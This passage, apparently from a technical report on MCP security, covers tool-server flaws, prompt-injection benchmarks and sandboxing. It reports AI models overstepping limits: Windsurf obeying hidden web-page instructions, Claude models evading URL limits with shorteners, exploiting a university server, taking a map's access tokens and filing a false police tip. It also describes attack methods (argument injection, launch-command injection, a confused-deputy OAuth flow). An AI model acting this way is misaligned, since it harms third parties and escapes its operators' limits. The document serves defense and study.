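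The Git server also had a tool, `git_diff`, that looked read-only but could write files. It compares the current files with another version, which the model names in an argument called `target`. The server passed `target` directly to Git's command line, which treats anything that begins with a hyphen as an option, and one of Git's options saves the comparison to a file. An agent could use this flaw, an argument injection tracked as CVE-2025-68144, to overwrite any file that the account could write to. The file would usually end up empty, because most such comparisons produce no output. The flaw destroys files but doesn't by itself run code.

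According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, `git_checkout` had the same weakness, and the severity score is 6.3 out of 10. The fix works roughly like this:

```python
def git_diff(repo, target):
    if target.startswith("-"):
        raise ValueError("options are not allowed")
    repo.rev_parse(target)  # fails unless target names a real version
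    return repo.git.diff(target)
```

INCIBE gives 2025.12.17 as the first fixed version and Cyata gives 2025.12.18, so the later one is the safer choice.

### Launch commands that outsiders can set

An MCP host keeps its list of servers in a file. Each entry for a local server contains a command that the host will run, so anyone who can add an entry can run a program.

The security company OX Security published a report about this on 15 April 2026. The official SDKs have a function that takes a command and its arguments, starts the program and then tries to exchange MCP messages with it. If the program is not an MCP server, the exchange fails and the function returns an error, but by then the command has run. This is how stdio works for a developer's own servers, but it becomes a security risk when a product accepts the command from somebody else. Many web applications for building AI agents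 have a settings page for adding MCP servers, and some passed whatever a visitor entered there to the SDK.

OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* calls this a "critical, systemic vulnerability" in the core of MCP. The researchers ran commands on six live platforms. The cases below come mainly from OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory*:

| Product | CVE | Who could set the command | Fix listed by OX Security |
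|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-30623 | A logged-in user | Version 1.83.7 |
| Bisheng | CVE-2026-33224 | Anyone, since registration is open | Marked as patched in April |
| DocsGPT | CVE-2026-26015 | Anyone who altered a network request | On the hosted service |
| Letta | None | A logged-in user who altered a request | On the hosted service |
| Upsonic | CVE-2026-30625 | Anyone who could define a task | Only a warning, from version 0.72.0 |
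| LangFlow | None | Anyone who could reach the application | None |
| GPT Researcher | CVE-2025-65720 | The author of a web page the user opened | None |
| Windsurf | CVE-2026-30615 | The author of a web page the agent read | None |

The advisory also lists Agent Zero (CVE-2026-30624), Fay (CVE-2026-30618), Jaaz (CVE-2026-30616) and Langchain-Chatchat (CVE-2026-30617) as unfixed. LangFlow was meant for local use, but OX Security found 915 instances on the public internet, and each gave a session token to any visitor who requested one. Letta's settings page offered only remote servers, but its backend still accepted stdio, so the researchers inserted a command into the outgoing request.

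OX Security first contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post whose author promotes a competing product, quotes Anthropic's reply that the design represents "a secure default". LangChain and FastMCP, whose libraries build on the SDK, gave similar answers. According to TechTalks' *Anthropic’s MCP vulnerability* (2026), the reasoning is that a universal standard should not restrict what developers may launch, so whoever accepts untrusted input is responsible for cleaning it. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports that Anthropic also told OX Security an attack needs "explicit user permission for the file change".

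Nobody disputes that the SDK runs whatever command it receives. It is harder to defend calling this a flaw in the protocol, because no MCP message contains the launch command. The command comes from configuration before the first message. Smimite, who audited an MCP server in response to the report, describes the finding more narrowly as untrusted launch parameters in MCP clients. According to Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE*, the security company ARMO argued that stdio is no more dangerous than `git clone` or `npm install`. That comparison is fair for a developer who chooses their own servers, but not for a web application that lets strangers choose them.

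Anthropic's point about permission fits coding assistants in which the agent proposes a change to the configuration file and the user approves it. It does not fit LangFlow, whose owner sees no prompt when a visitor adds a server. It also failed for Windsurf, which processed a page with hidden instructions, then added a server to its own configuration and ran the command without asking. OX Security reports that Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot all require at least one user action, but that the user may not know what the edit contains. People who approve nearly every prompt are unlikely to check.

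The advice to sanitize input has a more basic problem, which is that a permitted program may itself be able to run any command. Flowise followed the advice by permitting only a few programs and removing special characters, but OX Security got around this with `npx`, which was permitted and runs whatever command it is given (CVE-2026-40933). Upsonic's list of permitted commands failed in the same way. flyingpenguin argues that this refutes Anthropic's position. It also undermines one of OX Security's own proposals, that the SDK permit only certain commands. Many ordinary local servers start through `npx` or `python`, so the SDK would have to either break those servers or permit programs that an attacker can use. The claim that a change to the SDK would have "instantly protected" everyone downstream is therefore too strong.

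Two of the other proposals are better. If the SDK launched only programs described in a manifest written by the operator, an outsider who could not edit the manifest could not supply a command. OX Security also suggested a setting that developers must switch on before the SDK accepts a command that isn't fixed in the code. A product that deliberately lets users add their own servers would switch it on, but the setting might well have stopped the attacks on Letta and DocsGPT, whose settings pages did not offer stdio.

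The products are mostly at fault, because a web application should not let visitors choose which program it runs, but the SDK made this mistake easy. Other researchers had already reported the same kind of flaw in LibreChat, WeKnora and MCP Inspector (CVE-2025-49596). An application can avoid this flaw by letting users choose only from commands that its operator fixed in advance. If it must accept arbitrary commands, it should run them in a sandbox. Some vendors rejected OX Security's reports because they already sandboxed commands. OX Security concedes that sandboxing protects other users' data, though an attacker could still use the computing power.

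Since the first report, Anthropic has changed its security policy to advise caution with stdio adapters, but Model Context Protocol's July announcement lists no change to how clients launch local servers. The project's security policy now includes a trust model and a list of intentional behaviors that it does not accept as vulnerabilities. Its security guidance still describes stdio as "not inherently vulnerable" but recommends sandboxes and extra authorization for services that start servers on a client's behalf. OX Security has added more CVEs to its advisory, including CVE-2026-54449 for LangBot.

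### A hostile server and the program that connects to it

A remote server sends data to a program on the developer's laptop, and a flaw in that program can give the remote server as much access as a local one.

Early versions of hosts such as Claude Desktop could connect only to local servers. `mcp-remote` filled the gap. The host starts it like any stdio server, and it passes messages on to a remote server over HTTP. In July 2025 the security company JFrog disclosed CVE-2025-6514, which let the remote server run commands on the user's machine. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) describes the steps:

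1. The user adds a remote server's address to the host's configuration, and the host starts `mcp-remote`.
2. The remote server replies that the user has to log in.
3. `mcp-remote` asks for the address of the login page, and the hostile server returns a specially built one.
4. `mcp-remote` tries to open this address in the browser. On Windows, the library it uses for this puts the address into a command for PowerShell, a system shell, which runs the part that the attacker wrote as code.

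The attack needs no prompt injection or tool call, and the command may run before the model has received any message from the server. On macOS and Linux, the library does not use a shell, and JFrog could only start programs already on the machine, with little control over their arguments. The flaw has a severity score of 9.6 and affects versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15. Version 0.1.16 fixes it.

Users of a legitimate server could also be at risk if they connected over unencrypted HTTP, because someone on the same network could replace the server's reply. JFrog thinks this is likely inside companies, where people tend to trust servers on their own network.

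The Model Context Protocol's security guidance now requires clients to accept only `http` and `https` login addresses and never to open an address through a shell. The shell rule matters more, because JFrog found that even an address beginning with `http` could carry a command into PowerShell. Hosts that connect to remote servers directly no longer need `mcp-remote`, but they must follow the same rules in their own code.

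### Tokens that cover more than the task

Authority over a remote service usually comes from an access token. Anyone who obtains the token can use it from another machine until it expires or someone revokes it. The token's scopes, which list its permissions, limit what they can do.

The Model Context Protocol's guidance describes a token that leaks through a log file and gives access to all of a user's files and databases, plus administrative functions, because the server published every scope it supported and the client requested them all. The guidance recommends that clients start with a small set of scopes and request more when an operation first needs them. But it tells a client that gets no indication of which scopes it needs to request every scope the server publishes, on the grounds that a general-purpose client can't judge and the user can decide on the consent page. As a result,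 a server whose author is careless about scopes receives broad tokens by default.

If an MCP server accepts tokens issued for other services, someone who steals a token from one of those services can also use it on the MCP server. Some servers also forward such tokens unchanged to the service behind them, which may then treat them as if the MCP server had checked them. The MCP specification forbids both practices.

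In another attack, nobody steals a token. Suppose an MCP server gives clients access to an email service, and always identifies itself to that service under the same name:

1. The user logs in through the MCP server and approves its access to the email account. The email service stores a cookie in the browser to remember this.
2. The attacker registers a malicious client with the MCP server, giving the attacker's own address as the place to send login codes, and sends the user a link.
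3. The user clicks the link. The email service finds the cookie, takes the request for one the user has already approved, and skips its consent page.
4. The MCP server sends a login code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token and can then use the email account through the server.

The MCP server is the confused deputy because it lets the attacker use an approval that the user gave to a different client. The guidance requires the server to show its own consent page for each new client before it contacts the email service. That page must name the client and the address that will receive the code. The July revision deprecates the automatic registration used in step 2, although it still works for now. The current Model Context Protocol specification still includes a warning about this attack.

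### State handles and authorization

The July revision also changed where servers keep track of work that spans several calls. Previously, a remote server could give a client a session ID, which the client sent with each request without involving the model. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) proposed removing sessions because hosts kept them for different lengths of time. ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, while most desktop applications kept one until the application closed.

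A server that needs to keep state between calls now returns a handle, such as `bsk_a1b2c3` for a shopping basket, as part of a tool's result. The model includes this handle as an ordinary argument in later calls. The protocol has no special type for handles, so the client and the model can distinguish a handle from any other string only by its name and description.

Handles therefore appear in the conversation, and so in saved chats, support tickets and the prompts of other agents. Backslash Security warns that whoever has the string "can now gain access", but that is true only if the server treats the handle as proof of permission. Alexander compares handles to the identifiers of Google documents, which appear in web addresses and browser histories without giving every reader access. The old session IDs were less visible but had the same weakness. The Python SDK's session manager checked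 only the ID, not whether the logged-in user had started the session.

A server with logins has to identify the user anew for each call, and look up the handle among that user's data only:

```python
def add_item(request, basket_id, sku):
    user = verify_token(request)  # never taken from an argument
    basket = baskets.get((user.id, basket_id))
    if basket is None:
        raise NotFound("no such basket")
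    basket.add(sku)
```

If someone else presents a stolen `bsk_a1b2c3`, the server looks it up together with the thief's own user ID and finds nothing. The user ID must come from the verified token, because the model would fill in a `user_id` argument and planted text could change it. Under the guidance, servers with authorization MUST verify every request and MUST NOT treat possession of a handle as authentication. Tying the handle to the user is only a SHOULD, but without that or an equivalent ownership check, any logged-in user could use someone else's handle.

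A server without logins can check only the handle, so anyone who has the handle can use it. Alexander recommends giving the handle a limited lifetime and at least 128 bits of secure randomness, which makes it practically impossible to guess. A reference design from the Agentic AI Foundation also uses 128 random bits. This matters less for a local stdio server, since normally only the host can send it requests.

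The check on the user stops strangers but not a confused deputy. Suppose a developer has connected to a test database and a production database, and the model holds a handle for each. Planted text could cause the model to use the production handle for a command meant for the test database. The call passes the check because the token is genuine and both handles belong to the developer. The server could reduce the damage by making the production connection read-only when it creates the handle, so that no later argument can grant write access.

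## How common the exposure is and how often agents act on it

The attacks on the Git server, the Pacman repository and the WhatsApp user all worked for the researchers who designed them. To estimate how often something similar could happen to an ordinary developer, it is necessary to separate three claims that people often confuse:

- **Capability.** The server's code can open files or make network connections. The fetch server needs this to do its job.
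- **Exploitability.** The server has a flaw that lets an outsider's argument reach something it shouldn't, such as a private key.
- **Behavior.** An agent actually makes the harmful call.

Stealing an SSH key through a faulty path check requires all three. The GitHub attack needed no flaw in the server, and `postmark-mcp` leaked email without a flaw or a misled model. A high figure for one claim is therefore weak evidence for the others.

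### Servers that can touch files or the network

Li, Li and colleagues (2025) made an early measurement of what MCP servers can do in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*. They downloaded the source code of 2,562 servers listed in MCP Market, a public directory. Their program parsed the code and compared each function call with a list of calls that touch sensitive resources.

| Resource | Example of a matching call | Servers | Share |
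|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Opening a connection | 1,438 | 56% |
| System | Starting another program | 1,237 | 48% |
| Files | Opening or writing a file | 613 | 24% |
| Memory | Loading a library written in C | 25 | 1% |

Li and colleagues describe these servers as affected by "threats", but a matching call does not by itself make a server vulnerable. A weather server has to contact the weather service. The same `open()` call appears in a server that opens one fixed settings file, one that properly checks the path before opening it, and one that opens any path the model supplies.

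The search also misses some dangerous code because it skips third-party libraries. `git_add` read files from outside the repository through such a library. The other 76% of servers may still be able to access files. If they run locally without a sandbox, their processes have the same ambient permissions as those of the 24%, and a malicious update could add the missing file-access call.

The study's category totals probably count servers, not API calls, because they add up to 2,617, which is very close to the number of servers. If so, the study ranks developer tools as the most "API-intensive" category, with 626 calls, mainly because there are more of them. Similarly, projects with ten or fewer GitHub stars probably account for 1,837 of the reported calls because most servers have few stars.

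In a more recent study, from October 2026, Huang and colleagues found signs of file access in 2,131 of 4,806 servers (44%). They had a language model read each server's list of tools, and they drew on different server directories, so the increase from 24% doesn't show that servers have gained access over time.

### From 21,097 listings to 150 confirmed instances

That study is also the best evidence on exploitability for local servers. Huang and colleagues built a system called MCP-FSD, which collects servers, scans their code and then attacks some of them in a controlled setting. Its main counts are:

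| Count | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 21,097 | Listings in nine registries |
| 7,222 | Local open-source servers that the researchers tried to start |
| 4,806 | Servers in the final set that a language model sorted by function |
| 787 | Servers among those 4,806 that can handle files but whose function is something else |
| 4,292 | Servers whose source code the scanner could analyze |
| 2,818 | Servers among those 4,292 with at least one suspicious piece of code |
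| 150 | Confirmed instances, each a pair of one tool and one access policy |

These numbers look like a funnel, but the 2,818 servers are not a subset of the 787. The two counts come from separate checks.

Of the servers sorted into categories, 787 (16.4%) can handle files but are not in a filesystem category. Many need this access for good reason, such as a memory server that saves notes to disk. Huang and colleagues treat the mismatch only as a rough sign of where to look.

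The 2,818 servers contain code that looks unsafe. A language model read each repository and traced how paths from the tool's arguments reached file operations. It reported 10,304 findings, of which 36% involved missing checks and 62% involved checks that an attacker might defeat. The researchers tested two of their classifiers against about 300 hand-labeled examples each, and at least 95% of the positive results were correct. This accuracy only concerns whether the code looks unsafe. Some findings involve web addresses and could not expose a local file, and one repository can produce many findings by repeating the same mistake across its tools.

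Of the 150 confirmed cases, only 38 got past an explicit check in the code, and 144 needed only a plain path. Adding a competent path check to a server that has none would probably remove more real exposure than the scan's totals suggest.

### How the researchers decided what a tool should reach

To confirm a violation, MCP-FSD has to know which files a tool may legitimately use. Since the protocol has no field for this, the system infers a boundary for each tool:

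1. It reads the server's launch configuration for the working directory and any other folders the user has named.
2. It finds the arguments in the tool's schema that carry paths.
3. A language model drafts an access policy from this information and the tool's description.
4. The system widens the draft to include files that the server's code needs, such as its libraries.
5. It divides the result into folders the tool may write to and folders it may only read.

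For `git_add`, the result allowed reading and writing in the project folder but only reading in the libraries. MCP-FSD then placed a fake credential outside both areas and a harmless file inside the project. The language model proposed arguments aimed at the credential and revised them after each response until one worked or it reached the attempt limit.

Each candidate then went through three runs:

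| Run | Sandbox | What had to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | No | The reply contains the fake credential |
| Normal use | Yes | The tool does its job and the sandbox refuses nothing |
| The same attack | Yes | The reply does not contain the credential |

The attack on `git_add`, for example, staged and displayed the fake credential without a sandbox. With the sandbox, staging and displaying the harmless file still worked, but the attack produced a "permission denied" error. In 136 of the 150 instances, the researchers looked for the exact text of the credential. In the other 14, they looked for different evidence, such as a file the attack had written.

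All 150 instances passed the third run, but this is not a 100% success rate for sandboxing, because the total includes only instances where the sandbox stopped the attack. The test does show that a policy narrow enough to stop the attack could still leave the tool usable, at least for the one ordinary task the researchers tried. In some instances the sandboxed attack returned nothing, so the reply doesn't show which operation the sandbox blocked.

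The 150 instances do not give a rate for all servers, because the researchers chose which candidates to test and a single server can contribute several instances. Only servers that started could be tested, and 86% of the Python servers started, compared with 12% of the Rust servers. One registry, PulseMCP, supplied 84% of the servers that started. Any errors in the inferred boundaries also affect the results, and the test can miss unauthorized writes.

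Huang and colleagues reported 13 findings to the servers' maintainers. The two in Anthropic's Git server have fixes, and the rest still needed fixes or CVE numbers when the study ended.

Most importantly for a developer assessing overall risk, the test begins when the server receives the harmful call, so it assumes that an agent would make that call.

### Servers on the public internet

If a server accepts connections from anyone, attackers can reach it without going through an agent. In July 2026, the independent researcher Padilla searched eleven sources for such servers, including certificate records, code repositories and internet-wide scans (*Exposed by Design*, 2026). Four rounds of scanning over nine days found 640 working servers. Padilla ran automated attacks against 414 of them, reviewed the strongest results by hand and filed 68 security advisories.

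The automated tests flagged possible SSRF in 29 servers and possible command injection in 38, but these counts are less reliable than the 68 advisories because Padilla has not measured how often the tests are wrong. One confirmed SSRF case involved a document server with a tool that fetched any address. A request for the cloud metadata service took 11.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for a control address. The delay is good evidence that the server tried to connect, but weaker evidence that credentials were available, since an unanswered connection can also take a long time. Padilla retrieved no metadata, for ethical reasons.

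In the study, 380 of the 414 servers (91.8%) did not use OAuth. Some of these still required API keys or fixed tokens, though the fixed tokens in Padilla's advisories were often predictable or empty. The percentage is inflated because Padilla did not test candidates that answered the first request with an authentication error, so servers with a strict login rarely reached the sample. A more informative figure comes from the largest scan, where 106 of 464 servers (23%) let callers use tools without any credential.

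Padilla also counted 687 tools that could apparently run shell commands and did not ask for a login. Padilla identified them from their names, descriptions and schemas and sent only harmless test commands, so some may be restricted in ways their schemas don't show. But a working shell tool on an open server is a much more urgent problem than a file tool on a laptop, because anyone who finds it can run commands directly.

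Three days after the largest scan, 193 of its 464 servers (42%) no longer responded, so anyone who repeats the study will be testing a different set of servers. Only 9 of the 41 servers that Padilla had rated critical (22%) had stopped responding, so the most dangerous servers may stay online longer than the rest.

None of this covers local servers that use stdio, because external scans cannot reach them. Padilla thinks these local servers may be the majority of all MCP servers.

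### How often agents follow planted instructions

Estimates of how often agents make the harmful call range from about 15% to over 90%, mostly because researchers test different things.

The highest rates come from *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which connected agents to ten real MCP servers with 122 tools, including servers for filesystems, Git, email and managing cloud machines. A language model wrote 100 ordinary tasks, which needed an average of nearly six tools each, and 50 malicious requests, each with a plausible reason. The researchers ran each ordinary task five times, inserting one randomly chosen malicious request each time, for a total of 500 attempts per model and setup.

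The agents ran in either ReAct mode, where the model chose each tool call after seeing the previous result, or Plan-and-Execute mode, where it wrote a complete plan first.

| Model | Attack success, ReAct | Attack success, Plan-and-Execute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.6% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.8% | 87.8% |

Planning helped three of the four models, presumably because an agent that makes a plan before reading any hostile text can more easily notice a request that doesn't fit it. In ReAct mode, attacks meant to steal data succeeded in 86% to 95% of attempts, depending on the model. The models were more cautious about irreversible damage and sometimes asked for confirmation before destroying data or infrastructure.

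These figures are for models without added defenses. When Zhao and colleagues compared models in real hosts, GPT-5 had resisted every attempt. The difference probably comes from the attacks and from the protections that finished products add, although nobody has tested which matters more.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that more capable models are easier to manipulate because they follow complex instructions better. Their four models are too few to establish this, and newer results point the other way for some models. *COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, October 2026) tested nine models on 25 types of attack, using the same agent program for each model. Each type had five variants, and the researchers ran each variant three times per model. Attacks succeeded least often against two of the most capable models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But they succeeded slightly less often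 against two small models that ran on a single workstation (61% and 65%) than against GPT-5.5.

| Model | All attacks | Attacks through tools and servers | Attacks on the connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44.3% | 44.2% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.1% | 47.9% | 62.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.5% | 61.8% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 74.1% | 64.8% | 75.6% |
| Grok 4.3 | 81.6% | 73.9% | 80.0% |
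| Average of all nine | 64.4% | 62.5% | 71.4% |

The 64.4% average includes attacks that succeeded without the model's involvement, so it does not measure how often models followed hostile instructions. In one such attack, a malicious server reported success to the model while giving an attacker remote access to the machine. In another, DNS rebinding redirected the client to a different server, which worked with every model. Better models cannot prevent these attacks because nothing suspicious enters their context.

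Birhan and colleagues also had a second model scan the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tools' replies, which nearly halved the success rate of eight selected attacks. But a scanner can check a reply only after the server has run, so it can keep hostile text away from the model but can't undo what the server has done.

*INFUSE* (2026), another October benchmark, covers prompt injection in agents generally and reports lower rates. Across its models, a language model judge counted 19.6% of attacks as successful and a simpler automatic rule counted 15.4%, so the scoring method alone changed the result by about a quarter. The two scoring methods in *COPEX* also produced different rates for the same six attacks.

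Separate benchmarks test agents against hostile tool descriptions like the one in the WhatsApp case. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) summarizes the best known, MCPTox, which tested 20 agents with tools from 45 real servers. The attack success rate was 72.8% for the most vulnerable agent. In another benchmark, with 32 scenarios, the rate was almost 100% for GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

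All these percentages describe what happens after hostile text has reached an agent. None of the studies measured how often such text reaches real users' agents, so multiplying a benchmark rate by the number of MCP installations would not give the number of victims.

Agents may also behave differently in tests. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) examines how OpenAI's agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models made the right decision less often in evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was testing improved or worsened its decisions, depending on whether the information was correct. Benchmarks may therefore exaggerate how often agents misbehave in practice. However,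 the study did not cover planted instructions. Fixed benchmarks, like the fixed instructions Zhao and colleagues used, may understate what a determined attacker can do.

### Excessive use of tools without an attacker

Agents also use more privileges than a task needs when nobody is trying to mislead them. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) introduced ToolPrivBench, a benchmark that lets an agent choose between a low-privilege tool that is sufficient for the task and a more powerful one. Mainstream models commonly chose the more powerful tool, and did so more often after the weaker one had failed temporarily. Prompt instructions helped only a little after such failures. A brief network fault could therefore lead an agent to switch from a restricted MCP tool to an unrestricted one.

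*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), a follow-up study, ran all 544 ToolPrivBench scenarios on eight models. Adding each tool's level of privilege to its description reduced the choice of overly powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, or half. Irrelevant information in the same format had no such effect, so the agents were responding to the content, not the added length. In the best configuration, which also included an instruction to use the least privilege, the share of tasks that an agent completed without a risky tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%.

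That is a large improvement for a few words of text, but in almost half of the tasks the agent still used a risky tool or didn't finish. The method also depends on honest labels, so it has the same trust problem as tool annotations.

Real incidents are harder to count. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude models took unintended actions on real websites. Anthropic sorts the cases by what the models did, not by the protocol that connected their tools, so they can't be counted as MCP incidents. They show only that open network access made the actions possible.

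Anthropic limits the length of the URLs that some of its fetch tools accept, partly to block injection attacks. In one group of cases, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, several models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5, got around the limit with free URL shorteners. Each short URL met the limit, and the service then redirected the request to the long one. A limit on a tool's argument is therefore weak protection if the tool can still connect to any site that will expand the argument.

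In other cases, the models worked around obstacles on other people's systems:

- Claude Mythos Preview met an error in a university's public analysis tool. It found a script on the university's server that returned any file on request, used it to read the script's own code, and discovered a flaw there that let it run commands. It then finished its calculations on the server.
- Claude Mythos 5 took access tokens from a settings file that a local government's property map sends to every browser, and used them to query the map's server directly for data that normally costs money.
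- Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia police while carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. Anthropic believes the model was producing sample content and not trying to deceive anyone.

Anthropic considers the real-world impact of these cases minimal, and the cases much less serious than those in its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026). In those incidents, Claude models reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems.

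These reports can't be used to calculate a rate because they list the incidents Anthropic found but not the number of sessions without incidents. Detection may also be slow. The model sent the police tip on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September. Although the police department had already marked the tip as spam, it called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which prevents such actions whether or not a model follows its instructions.

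## Isolating the server process on its machine

A sandbox limits which files a tool server can open and which network connections it can make, and these limits hold even if the model misjudges its task. The reference Filesystem server checked paths in its own code, and one badly placed `catch` block let requests bypass those checks. A sandbox moves the check into the operating system, which opens a file only if both the account's permissions and the sandbox's policy allow it.

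Enforcing the policy in the operating system solves several problems that each server's author would otherwise have to solve alone. If `/data/proj/notes` is a symbolic link to an SSH key, the server's code may accept the path, but the operating system follows the link and applies the policy to the key itself. It does this while opening the file, so another program can't swap the file after the check. The policy also applies whether the path came from the developer or from a web page. Anthropic writes that the boundary of Claude Code's sandbox "holds regardless of what the model chose to run".

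### Separate accounts and kernel rules

The oldest way to confine a server is to run it under another user account. The operating system's kernel, which handles every request to open a file, then treats the server as a user who doesn't own the developer's files. SSH normally rejects a private key that other accounts can read, so the server almost certainly can't read the developer's key. It can still read any files the developer has left readable to everyone, and it can still use the network. The developer also has to give the new account access to the project, which is a nuisance on a personal laptop. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, automates this on Windows. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, Codex's strongest Windows mode can run commands under dedicated accounts with few privileges and add firewall rules.

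Most operating systems can attach a policy to a single process, in addition to the account's permissions. On Linux, a program can use Landlock without administrator rights to give up access to files for itself and everything it starts. AppArmor and SELinux enforce policies that an administrator installs. An AppArmor policy lists file paths, while SELinux compares labels on files and processes. On macOS, Seatbelt applies a profile to a program. A Windows AppContainer starts with almost no access to the user's files and needs an explicit grant for each folder.

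Linux can also filter system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel. A seccomp filter can block particular calls from a server, such as the one that mounts a disk. But the filter receives a file path only as a memory address, so it can't distinguish `main.py` from an SSH key. It is therefore useful mainly alongside file rules.

Under any of these policies, the server still shares the laptop's kernel and file tree. It can still reach everything the policy permits, and the policy has to allow whatever the server legitimately needs, including its libraries and a place for temporary files. These policies add little delay, however, because there is no second system to start. *Sandlock* (2026), which confines agent code with Linux features that need no administrator rights, has a startup target of under 10 milliseconds.

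### Containers

A Linux namespace gives a process its own view of part of the system. In a separate mount namespace, the server has its own file tree and can't see folders outside it. A separate network namespace can have no outside connection. A container combines namespaces with an image, which is a package of the files the program needs. It usually also has a seccomp filter and limits on memory and processor time.

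Containers are easier to get right than a list of forbidden folders. To write such a list, the developer has to know where every program on the laptop keeps its credentials. A container starts with only its image, and the developer adds the folders the server needs.

Bubblewrap creates namespaces for a single command without a container image, and both Claude Code and Codex use it on Linux. On Ubuntu 24.04 and later, the default AppArmor policy prevents bubblewrap from creating the namespaces it needs, so the user has to add an exception first.

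*Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (2025) contrasts containers, which share their host machine's kernel, with virtual machines, which run a complete operating system. A flaw in the shared kernel can let hostile code out of a container. On macOS and Windows, Docker runs Linux containers inside a virtual machine, so they share the virtual machine's kernel instead of the host machine's.

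Bühler and colleagues measured how much containers slow down MCP servers. On macOS, starting a server in a container took roughly 150 to 300 milliseconds longer than starting it directly. On Debian Linux, it took up to 400 milliseconds longer for some servers. After startup, each operation took less than a millisecond longer. The relative slowdown was greatest for lightweight servers, such as the one for Google Maps, which do little work of their own.

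*Sandlock* argues that containers are excessive for a Python script that runs for 50 milliseconds. That is a fair objection for an agent that starts hundreds of short scripts, but a stdio server typically runs for a whole session, so its container has to start only once.

### Separate kernels and WebAssembly

gVisor, a sandbox from Google, puts a second kernel between the container and the real one. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) explains its two main parts. The Sentry is an ordinary program that intercepts most of the container's system calls and carries them out itself, and the Gofer handles access to files. Hostile code in the container therefore has far less direct contact with the real kernel and its flaws. In return, system calls take longer, and build tools that depend on subtle kernel behavior may not work. gVisor also doesn't necessarily make private copies of files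 that come from the machine underneath, so containers can still share data in storage.

A lightweight virtual machine has its own complete kernel on virtual hardware. Kata Containers runs each container inside one. *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) rates gVisor's isolation as weaker than Kata's because the underlying operating system still handles some of gVisor's system calls. A virtual machine needs more memory than an ordinary container and usually takes longer to start. Virtual machines on the same host still share the software that runs them, and the server can still access any folder the developer mounts in its virtual machine.

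A server's author can also compile the program to WebAssembly, a portable format that a small runtime executes. The program can't make system calls directly. It reaches the outside world only through functions that the runtime supplies, which a standard called WASI defines for files, clocks and other resources. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) describes an MCP server auditing tool that uses WASI to give each program selected environment variables and one data folder, and to block or control its connections by default.

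This suits a server like `read-file` well, but the server must run in that format, and many existing servers are Node.js or Python programs that would need adapting. The auditing tool can also run ordinary stdio servers, though without the same containment, and its authors recommend Docker or bubblewrap for untrusted ones.

How much isolation a server needs depends on what the attacker controls. An attacker who plants a web page controls only the arguments of a tool call, and usually can't exploit the kernel with a file path. A container or kernel rules are probably enough for a server whose code the developer trusts. For a server from an unknown author, gVisor or a virtual machine is worth the extra overhead, since the server's code can attack the kernel directly.

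### What hosts confine by default

A developer who turns on a host's sandbox could easily assume that it covers the MCP servers too. By default, none of these three hosts confines a local server:

| Host | Sandbox for shell commands | Local MCP servers | How to confine a server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Off until the user turns it on | Run with the user's full access | Wrap the server, or run all of Claude Code in a sandbox |
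| Codex | On, with no network and writes only in the workspace | Outside the command sandbox | Start the server through a container or another sandbox |
| Visual Studio Code | A separate setting from the one for MCP servers | Unconfined | Set `sandboxEnabled` for the server, on macOS or Linux |

Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start. Local MCP servers and the assistant's built-in file tools run outside it, and the servers "run with your full access", according to Anthropic's documentation. Even a sandboxed command can read nearly the whole disk by default, including credential files, although it can write only to the project and a temporary folder. If the sandbox can't start, for example because bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user has changed a setting.

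Anthropic also publishes the underlying software, sandbox-runtime, as a separate package. According to Anthropic's guide to sandbox environments, a user can run either a single MCP server or all of Claude Code through the package's `srt` command. By default, `srt` blocks the network and permits writes only in a few of its own folders. To keep the server away from credentials, the user should also add rules against reading them. The package is still a research preview, and its configuration format may change.

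Codex is stricter with commands. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes a boundary that applies automatically in the default mode. But the permission profiles behind it govern only local commands, and OpenAI says MCP servers "use their own controls". One such control is approval. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says Codex always asks before an MCP call if the tool's annotation marks it as destructive. That protects the user only if the server's author wrote an honest annotation.

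A change to the Codex documentation, *Update README.md (#2564)*, explains that leaving trusted MCP tools outside the sandbox is intentional, because users have chosen them and they often need to connect to outside services. This makes sense for an issue tracker, but it is a weak reason to leave `read-file` unconfined, since that tool needs access to only one folder and no network connection.

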